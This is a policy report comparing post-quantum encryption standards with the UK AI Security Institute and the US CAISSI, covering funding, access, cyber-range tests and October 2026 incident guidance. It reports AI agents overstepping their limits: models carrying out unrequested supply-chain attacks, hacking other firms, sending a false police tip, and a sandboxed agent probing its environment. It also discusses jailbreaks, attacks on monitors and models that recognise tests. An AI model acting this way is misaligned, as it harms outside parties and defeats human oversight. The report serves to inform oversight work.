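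The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* cites experts who think China is acting partly because it fears American "back doors" and wants to rely on its own technology. The fear has a precedent in a random number generator that NIST withdrew from its recommendations in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted a weakness in it. An open contest makes it harder to plant a weakness, but a government that suspects a hidden flaw may not be reassured just because nobody has found one.

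The mathematics also differs. StratNews Global, in an article that quotes the Tsinghua University professor Wang Xiaoyun, reports that Chinese cryptographers have focused on "structureless" lattices. These lack the regular pattern found in the equations of NIST's lattice standards, so keys are larger but an attacker has less to exploit. Two sets of standards would make it harder for Chinese and foreign products to work together, though if one set failed, the other might survive.

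Other countries can combine NIST's schemes with their own. Vietnam's draft standards include ML-KEM and ML-DSA alongside a signature scheme that Vietnamese researchers developed partly from SPHINCS+, the basis of SLH-DSA. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam avance ses pions dans la cryptographie post-quantique* describes the aim as mastering the whole technology, from the mathematics to the hardware. The June order makes the US State Department responsible for persuading more governments to adopt NIST's schemes.

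### Quantum policy and allies

American policy is much more guarded about quantum computers themselves. In 2018 Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, but parts of it lapsed in September 2023. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, who also sponsor the Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced a renewal in January 2026. In FedScoop's *Quantum initiative reauthorization gets reboot in Senate*, Young says that the country must "outcompete China". The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously in April, according to Nextgov's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026) and Cantwell's office. There is no sign of a full Senate vote since then.

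The U.S. Senate's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) would authorise $85 million a year for NIST's quantum research and its industry consortium, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's summary. That is more than eight times the American AI testers' budget for 2026. As introduced, the bill would give the White House science office a year to write a strategy for international cooperation, covering joint research, testing and compatible technology with allies. The strategy could also include "other countries" where that serves American interests, a looser rule than the AI bill's exclusion of China. The bill also calls for coordination with allies on possible export controls and for protecting joint research from theft.

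Export controls already restrict this cooperation. In September 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced quantum computers and some of the equipment used to build them, with an exception for partners that had adopted equivalent controls. The White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), a second executive order from June, calls for aligning export controls, investment restrictions and research security more closely with allies. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *United States Administration Issues New Executive Order on Quantum Innovation* (2026), expects this could lead to new rules.

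The United States and China still cooperate on measurement. According to a Chinese state media report, *China erzielt neue Fortschritte bei internationalen Standards für Quantentechnologie* (王, 2026), the two countries and Canada jointly proposed a project on measuring devices that handle single particles of light. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC approved it in August 2026. The project is meant to set priorities for standards on single-photon detectors. Agreeing on how to measure a detector presumably reveals much less than sharing a design for a better one.

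No government seems to have a quantum body comparable to an AI safety institute. The closest is an American centre for assessing the performance of quantum computers, which the second order requires the Energy Department to set up by 19 December 2026. The centre would help officials judge how far the technology has advanced, much as AI institutes track the abilities of models, but its remit does not include searching for unknown dangers. There may be less need for that, since governments already know the main danger of a large quantum computer and have standards that protect against it.

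### What carries over to AI testing

NIST could publish its candidates because a good encryption scheme stays safe even if an attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the key is secret. An AI test, however, loses much of its usefulness if developers can prepare for it, and some test questions are dangerous to publish, such as those that set out the steps for making a pathogen.

The two fields also differ in access. The cryptographers handed over complete descriptions and code because they wanted people to use their schemes. An AI company that gave away its best model would lose much of its business, so outside testers usually need its permission. Models that anyone can download are an exception, and researchers abroad can attack them much as Castryck and Decru attacked SIKE. But if the researchers find something dangerous, the developer cannot recall the copies, whereas NIST could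 drop SIKE before it became a standard.

Experts can also agree more easily on when an encryption scheme has failed. Someone who breaks one can prove it by recovering a secret key. Testers may need a human uplift study to show that an AI model gives dangerous help to novices, and experts can still dispute how much help is too much. Cryptographers also had years to attack the same candidates, whereas AI companies often replace a model within months.

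Of NIST's practices, explaining decisions applies best to AI safety institutes. NIST published reports on why it kept some schemes and dropped others, and an AI institute could similarly publish its criteria, scoring methods and human baselines for foreign experts to criticise. NIST's use of backups also applies, because an institute that uses several kinds of test is less likely to miss a danger than one that relies on a single score.

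The competition supports the race argument's premise that testers in one country see only part of the problem. It gives less support to the conclusion that governments need a network of institutes, because an open call was enough to attract the foreign researchers. The case for a network is stronger when the material is too sensitive for an open call, as is more often true in AI.

AI models now help find weaknesses in encryption. Researchers at Tampere University in Finland and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University used them to examine China's proposals, and Madata.gr reports 556 security findings in the first two months. Chinese models contributed to 63 of them. All the weaknesses were in experimental schemes, and none affected encryption already in wide use. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies urged organisations to switch to quantum-safe encryption faster, after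 US security officials warned about AI-related discoveries. An AI institute may therefore need to test whether a model can break encryption before a quantum computer does. If the institute finds a serious weakness in a scheme already in use, it will have to warn foreign governments without telling attackers how to exploit the weakness.

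## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute

The researchers who attacked NIST's candidate encryption schemes had complete descriptions of them, but British AI testers need access to models owned by mostly American companies, and no British law obliges those companies to provide it. UK AISI has still tested several of the most capable models before their release, so its record is good evidence of how much access a government can get through voluntary cooperation.

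### How the institute is built

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* traces the institute, which took over from the £100 million taskforce, to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between then-Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the speed of progress surprised even the company heads. The heads of companies that UK AISI tests therefore helped persuade the government to create it.

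The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that governments could regulate AI well only if they understood it better. Testing was therefore partly a preparation for rules, which Britain has not passed, although it has since done a great deal of testing.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. It would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers removed bias in AI systems and freedom of speech from its agenda but kept the danger of losing control of AI. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them.

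AISI's research changed less than its name, and it still covers subjects that are not security in the narrow sense. In September 2025 the institute reported on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and in December *Science* published AISI's study of how AI models persuade people.

In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, under the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The move brought the testers closer to the prime minister, who can act on their warnings, but also made them more dependent on him. Because no statute establishes the institute, ministers could rename it and move it by announcement.

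Its leaders have changed too. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the institute at the end of 2025. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, and he now leads it with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who helped build its research programme, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of that month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

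UK AISI describes itself as a "startup in the government". It recruited its first leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. It had just over 30 researchers by May 2024 and roughly 100 employees two years later. Because it pays less than AI companies do, it depends on people who value the work and the access.

The institute is well funded compared with its counterparts. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, puts the budget of the American institute at roughly an eighth of the British institute's. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million for testing new systems and developing technical standards. HM Treasury's announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not specify the period the money covers, but it equals perhaps two years' spending at the current rate. The pledge followed months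 of security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, which supports work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund chose its first 60 projects in February 2026, and new partners had raised its total to £27 million by then.

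### Access by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the institute test models before release. It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and one with the voice company ElevenLabs.

Under these arrangements, companies give the institute's testers much more access than customers get. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) describes voluntary work in 2025 for which Anthropic and OpenAI provided deep access to their systems. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's staff have also run attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their own systems.

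Companies can also legally refuse to give the institute access to their models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham faced questions about the report in the Commons and acknowledged that AI posed risks to national security, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By October the institute was testing the latest models again.

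The American government can also cut off the institute's access, even if the institute has good relations with Anthropic or OpenAI. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes the alarm among AI experts outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in July that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most important capabilities.

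When testers find a fault, they tell the company, which decides what to do. Before one model's launch, for example, testers found several serious weaknesses that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them. The industry as a whole also shows signs of progress. The institute's staff look for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

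It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to the institute, since the companies have their own reasons to protect their models. The testers still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports their view that the differences between systems usually depend on how much effort each company has made. The institute does not penalise companies that make little effort.

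The government can act on a finding without the company's consent. In April 2026, after the institute had tested Mythos, ministers sent an open letter to business leaders. The law firm Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* quotes their warning that the model was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any before it. The ministers also set out steps for firms to take to protect themselves. A warning from the government's own testers is easier to trust than one that repeats Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

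### Company contributions and independence

The October package also included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the institute tests, will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The nominal value of those credits could be twice the government's funding. Google DeepMind is also a partner.

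The lab is separate from the institute, and there is no evidence that the credits have influenced a test. The credits are worth less than cash because the lab can spend them only on the donors' models, and they probably cost the donors less than their face value. The risk is indirect, because Narayan both promotes the lab and oversees the institute. If the institute found a serious fault in a donor's model, he would have to weigh publishing it against the goodwill that both bodies depend on.

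The published results do not settle whether the institute is independent of its donors. In December 2026 it published striking findings about the hacking skills of two OpenAI models, but a company can tolerate news that its product is very capable. A better test of independence would be a report that a donor's safeguards are weak, published just before the donor releases a model.

Some of the people involved have also moved closer to the industry. Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector while in office. A September 2026 letter published by the UK Parliament raised concerns about a global lobbying job for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Neither man runs the institute's tests, but MPs who hear that the institute is independent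 may reasonably ask who verifies its independence.

Parliament has had some trouble scrutinising the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it requested in July. The institute could answer some of these doubts without a new law by publishing its agreements with companies and committing in advance to a release date for each result.

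### What the tests have found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests. In one study, non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task as people who had only the internet. Models' success rates on tests of some of the skills needed to copy themselves across the internet rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The testers thought models would probably still fail to copy themselves outside the laboratory.

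The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests, a finding that held for about seven months.

#### Simulated networks

For its hardest cyber tests, the institute builds simulated computer networks called ranges. The model must break in and work its way through the network to a goal without human help. This is harder than a capture-the-flag task because the model has to get many different steps right in a row.

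In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended network. Mythos did somewhat better than earlier models on capture-the-flag tasks and much better on the simulated attacks. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulations from start to finish. In May the institute reported that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It had previously found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own doubled every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

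The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company with valuable research. It has stronger security, and the designers deliberately left no way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but on 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports.

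The range had taken five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. De Zoete said the institute had expected its ranges to last much longer, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A test solved on the first attempt can show that a model has passed a certain level but not by how much, and the testers need a new test before they can compare the next model.

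The simulated company had no security staff to notice the attack, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public version from helping with one. The National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute's earlier work supports that, since models did better when testers gave them more computing power than standard tests allow.

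OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-launch version and that the released model had stricter protections. GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks by the time the public learned of the result, and the company alone had decided that the protections were good enough.

Safeguards on a company's own servers also limit access to a capability only until open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, catch up. In July 2026 the institute found that the best open-weight models had about the same cyber skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

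#### Actions nobody asked for

The ranges measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. A separate worry is that a model will attack targets nobody gave it. This happened in July 2026 during one of the institute's routine cyber tests, in which Schwab and colleagues count nineteen unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

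The institute already had reason to doubt its containment. In April its engineers put an AI agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to see what it could learn. Despite their precautions, it worked out the institute's name, one operator's identity and a timeline of some of the research. After the July incident, the institute published its own account and changed its security. In October it acknowledged that some of the work was unfinished.

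In September it reported on the same kind of behaviour in a full simulation, where no real system was at risk. GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off did so in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates may not carry over to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask for anything like a cyber-attack. The comparison between the two models is more useful, because it suggests that the more capable model was not more restrained.

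These findings complicate the case for a national institute. The AI Security Institute learned and published something that companies might have preferred to keep quiet. But it also put outsiders at risk, which is a reason for someone other than the institute to inspect its security.

### The directors' letter of November 2026

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops a more capable successor, which then develops the next. They thought this had come much closer in recent months.

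Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives the fullest account of the evidence. The directors drew on three years of their own research and on figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. At Anthropic, Claude models under human supervision led 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a new model developed without human involvement.

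The argument holds even if automation is only partial. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Errors those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. The directors saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, as UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports.

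Secrecy makes this harder to monitor. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An institute that mainly tests models about to be released would learn about these internal models late or not at all.

The directors acknowledged the weak points. A shortage of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures come from the companies' own assessments. The OpenAI figure measures how much work the agents do, not how useful it is, and six days of mediocre experiments might add little. The letter is therefore better evidence that AI companies are changing how they work than that their progress is about to run out of control.

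Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it to a parliamentary committee the next day. He set out four principles: people must stay in control of AI, developers must be open about risks, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must be used for good. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

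The reply did not include new powers for the institute. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation. The bill he promised to pass covers the cyber security of essential services, data centres and similar businesses, not the development of AI models. The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. But the directors had warned that outsiders often cannot check whether developers keep to their own safety limits, and voluntary standards help with that only if companies let outsiders check.

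### Should the institute have powers in law?

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won the election, its government worked on a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. No such law has followed. An unsigned briefing, Professor R's *UK AI safety testing is becoming voluntary*, reports that the government plans no binding legislation in the immediate term.

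The reported bill combined two changes that a government could make separately. Arm's-length status would protect the institute from ministers, who could no longer move it or change its mandate by announcement and would find it harder to withhold an awkward finding. Burnham published a letter that supported his plans for the G20, but nobody knows whether he would have published one that embarrassed him. The second change, binding commitments, would protect the public from companies, but someone would have to enforce them.

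Supporters of binding rules think recent events have made the voluntary approach inadequate. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the 2024 promise was based on dangers that were still hypothetical, whereas Mythos has since found thousands of unknown security weaknesses. In the letter published by the UK Parliament, the writer asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Stuart Harvey, a software executive, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The campaign group ControlAI goes much further and wants a regulator that licenses the developers of the most advanced models and prohibits some capabilities, including AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

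One argument for keeping cooperation voluntary is that companies have already given the institute models without safeguards, early versions, internal monitors and figures on their own research. A law would have to define what companies must share, and they might then share nothing more. Their staff may also speak less freely to officials who can fine them. And the institute can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, which helps when a test that took five months to build is useful for only an afternoon.

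Britain also has limited leverage. The government could fine a company or close the British market to it, but that market is worth much less to an American developer than the American one. Closing it would also cut off British businesses and the new biosecurity lab from the company's models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. A joint demand from several countries would be harder for a developer to refuse. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

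A legal duty to provide access would help if a company held back a model to save time or avoid criticism. But if the White House asked an American company to hold one back, the company would probably obey its own government over British law. The reported threat to access in September 2026 was at least partly of this kind. Legal access also does not guarantee that the institute will understand a model. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Tony Rost argues that even full access to a model's inner workings and training records does not solve the problem of models that recognise tests and change their behaviour.

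The worry about losing companies' cooperation applies much less to a duty to report than to a power to block releases or punish companies for what a test finds. Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents, tell the institute about powerful models that they use only internally, and give reasons when they refuse a test. A separate regulator could deal with companies that fail to report, so the institute could stay out of enforcement. Such a law would not have given the testers access to Anthropic's model in September, but MPs could have learned of the refusal through the required reporting instead of from a newspaper.

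## The United States: from safety institute to CAISSI

The American body has two advantages over its British counterpart. Most of the companies whose models it tests are in the United States, so no foreign government can cut off its access to them. It is also part of NIST, which researchers abroad already know from its encryption work. But it has much less money than the British body, and by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its test reports.

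### From November 2023 to October 2026

The Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It put the institute in NIST to test advanced models, write guidelines and do research. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser to Biden. She reported to the head of NIST, who reports to the secretary of commerce.

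In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The testers look for dangerous capabilities such as offensive hacking and help with making weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The agreements gave the institute no extra money and no legal right to the models.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. The institute survived, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its mandate changed too. The centre kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also had to assess foreign AI systems, including for back doors, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American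 technology by foreign governments.

That last task could complicate its work with foreign partners. The EU AI Office, for example, enforces the kind of regulation that the American centre has to resist. When the centre tells European officials that a test is unreliable or a safeguard unnecessary, they have to consider whether it is making a technical judgement or arguing on behalf of American companies. The task is less prominent in NIST's own descriptions of the centre. NIST's January workshop slides (2026) say that it "facilitates testing and collaborative research" on commercial AI systems, and do not mention foreign rules.

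The latest change was mostly in vocabulary. ExecutiveGov reports that at the end of September 2026 Trump ordered executive branch agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in official communications and in documents that are not laws. By 30 September NIST had retitled its AI web page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The page still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards. In October CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

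| Step | Mandate | Money | Head and staff | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: AI Safety Institute | Tests, guidelines and research | Up to $10 million, from 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly from February 2024 | NIST and the Commerce Department |
| August 2024: company agreements | Same, with access to OpenAI and Anthropic models | No change | No change | No change |
| June 2025: CAISI | More focus on national security and foreign AI; resist foreign regulation of US firms | About the same | Two directors came and went in 2026 | No formal change |
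| October 2026: CAISSI | No known change | About $10 million | Acting director; some staff have left | Formally the same, informally also the White House |

The budget has barely changed in three years, although harder tests, such as the British institute's simulated networks, take more work to build.

### Directors, reports and the White House

In April 2026 Collin Burns became the centre's director and lost the job within a week. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

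A director who tests a former employer's models has a conflict of interest, but the government could have kept Burns out of decisions about Anthropic. Many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, so the centre will find it harder to recruit experts if the White House rules out former staff of whichever company it is quarrelling with.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over later in April and resigned in July. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the administration did not explain why. However, Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that an official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and was already considering candidates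 for the permanent post.

He was still doing both jobs on 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the AP that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget was still $10 million a year.

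Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it said that Trump had established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks. It also promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI for the benefit of the American people". The statement did not explain why the reports stopped or who decides whether they resume.

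The centre still publishes some work. It helped write new guidance in October, and in November NIST published the findings of a workshop on AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But the centre no longer publishes the kind of report most likely to embarrass a company, one that tells the public which models failed a safety test.

### The incident guidance of October 2026

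On 16 October 2026 CAISSI published ten voluntary practices for AI agents that do things nobody asked them to do. Its partners were the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The work began before most of that summer's incidents became public. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026) trace the work to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to existing incident-response procedures.

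The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. A near-miss is an event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. National Law Review notes that the AI system is the source of the trouble in such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident the computer system is the target. An agent might cause harm without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or operating machinery in a way nobody allowed.

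Suppose a company asks an agent to break into a practice server. Doing so is the agent's job. If it also breaks into another company's server to look for the answers, that is a control incident. But if it attacks the second server because it is following instructions a hacker hid in a web page, the event falls outside the definition.

Most of the advice concerns what the company should do before the test. It should give the agent only the access it needs, use disposable machines, block every network connection not on a short approved list, and route the approved connections through a monitored gateway. The company should assume that agents will often find gaps in these controls, and take particular care to prevent them from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders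 should approve the level of risk before a run starts. Other AI systems may help test the controls, but only where an agent that strays could not harm critical systems.

While the agent works, the company should watch the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. It can also place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it should not be. The monitors need protection too, because they may be AI models and an agent's output could contain an attack on the monitor that reads it.

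If the agent breaks into the second server, the company should shut the agent down automatically and pause similar agents. It should keep the model's weights and the logs, including actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because related models may share the same faults. The company should then cancel any passwords and keys the agent obtained and rebuild the systems it compromised.

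Before restarting, the company should check that the new controls would have stopped the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. Incidents during training need extra care because the model adjusts to whatever is rewarded, so a clumsy correction could teach it to hide the behaviour rather than stop. Under the guidance, recovery procedures should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

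The company should also tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its target. After making any legally required reports, it should share what it learned, including from near-misses, with CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, it should also tell the public as early as feasible.

Prompt reporting would be a change from current practice. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half of the actions affected an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

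He objects that the guidance is for AI companies and does little to help potential victims protect themselves. He also thinks the definition is too narrow, because a business suffers the same damage whether the agent misbehaved on its own or followed a hacker's instructions. He sells security services to such businesses, so he has an interest in saying they need more protection, but both points are reasonable. The narrow definition does have the advantage of separating failures of the AI system's own behaviour from attacks that ordinary security teams already know how to classify.

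The guidance has no penalties, but a company that ignored it might find it harder to defend a lawsuit. According to a National Law Review article, the guidance will probably become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. The article is by lawyers, one of whom contributes to the NIST consortium that works on such questions, and no court seems to have tested the idea yet.

NIST also plans to update its main guide on responding to incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cyber-attacks that involve AI, and another may cover misuse and malfunction. Advice on containing an agent is of little use to a rival. Foreign institutes can use all of this guidance freely, including the British one, which has had incidents of its own.

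### Working with companies

The centre works voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The companies seem to value the arrangement, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A favourable result from a government tester is worth more to a company than its own assurances. Companies may also prefer to deal with one federal body that cannot punish them rather than with different rules in every state.

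NIST also runs a consortium in which companies, researchers and other organisations discuss AI testing. Its task group on the abilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents commented on the October guidance. Such comments help NIST avoid advice that laboratories can't follow in practice. The drawback is that some of the companies the guidance is meant to restrain also helped to shape it.

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked other companies, Trump signed a separate accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The six companies promised internal controls and independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not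 "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The accord covers more companies than the centre's known agreements and deals directly with the summer's incidents. But it has no legal force, and Trump described it as "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. CAISSI would be an obvious choice to check the auditors' work, since it already tests several of these companies' models. It would need more staff and money, and people would be more likely to believe its conclusions if it published them.

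### The NSA's centre and the Super Intelligence Force

The NSA has had its own AI centre since 2023, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISSI's work is more open because its June 2025 mandate is to lead unclassified tests of AI systems that might threaten national security. That leaves much of the classified work to the NSA and other agencies. The NSA also knows more about foreign hackers and can judge whether a model's technique is new to them. A company that wants advice on an ordinary test, or a foreign institute that wants to compare methods, will probably find CAISSI easier to talk to.

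The division of work is less neat under the October guidance, because companies are asked to send voluntary reports to both centres. This could help if the two centres analyse the reports together. But some companies may hesitate to tell an intelligence agency about an embarrassing failure, especially if their foreign customers already worry about American surveillance.

Other parts of the government have sometimes worked without the centre. NDTV reports that the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a July 2026 initiative to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across federal agencies, although the Commerce Department took part. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. Lutnick lifted the ban after saying the company had dealt with the government's concerns. If the centre had published a test of the models,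 outsiders could have learned what those concerns were.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, could widen this gap. Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI to keep the United States in the lead, and to manage relations with companies, consumers and other groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none of the four comes from NIST or the Commerce Department.

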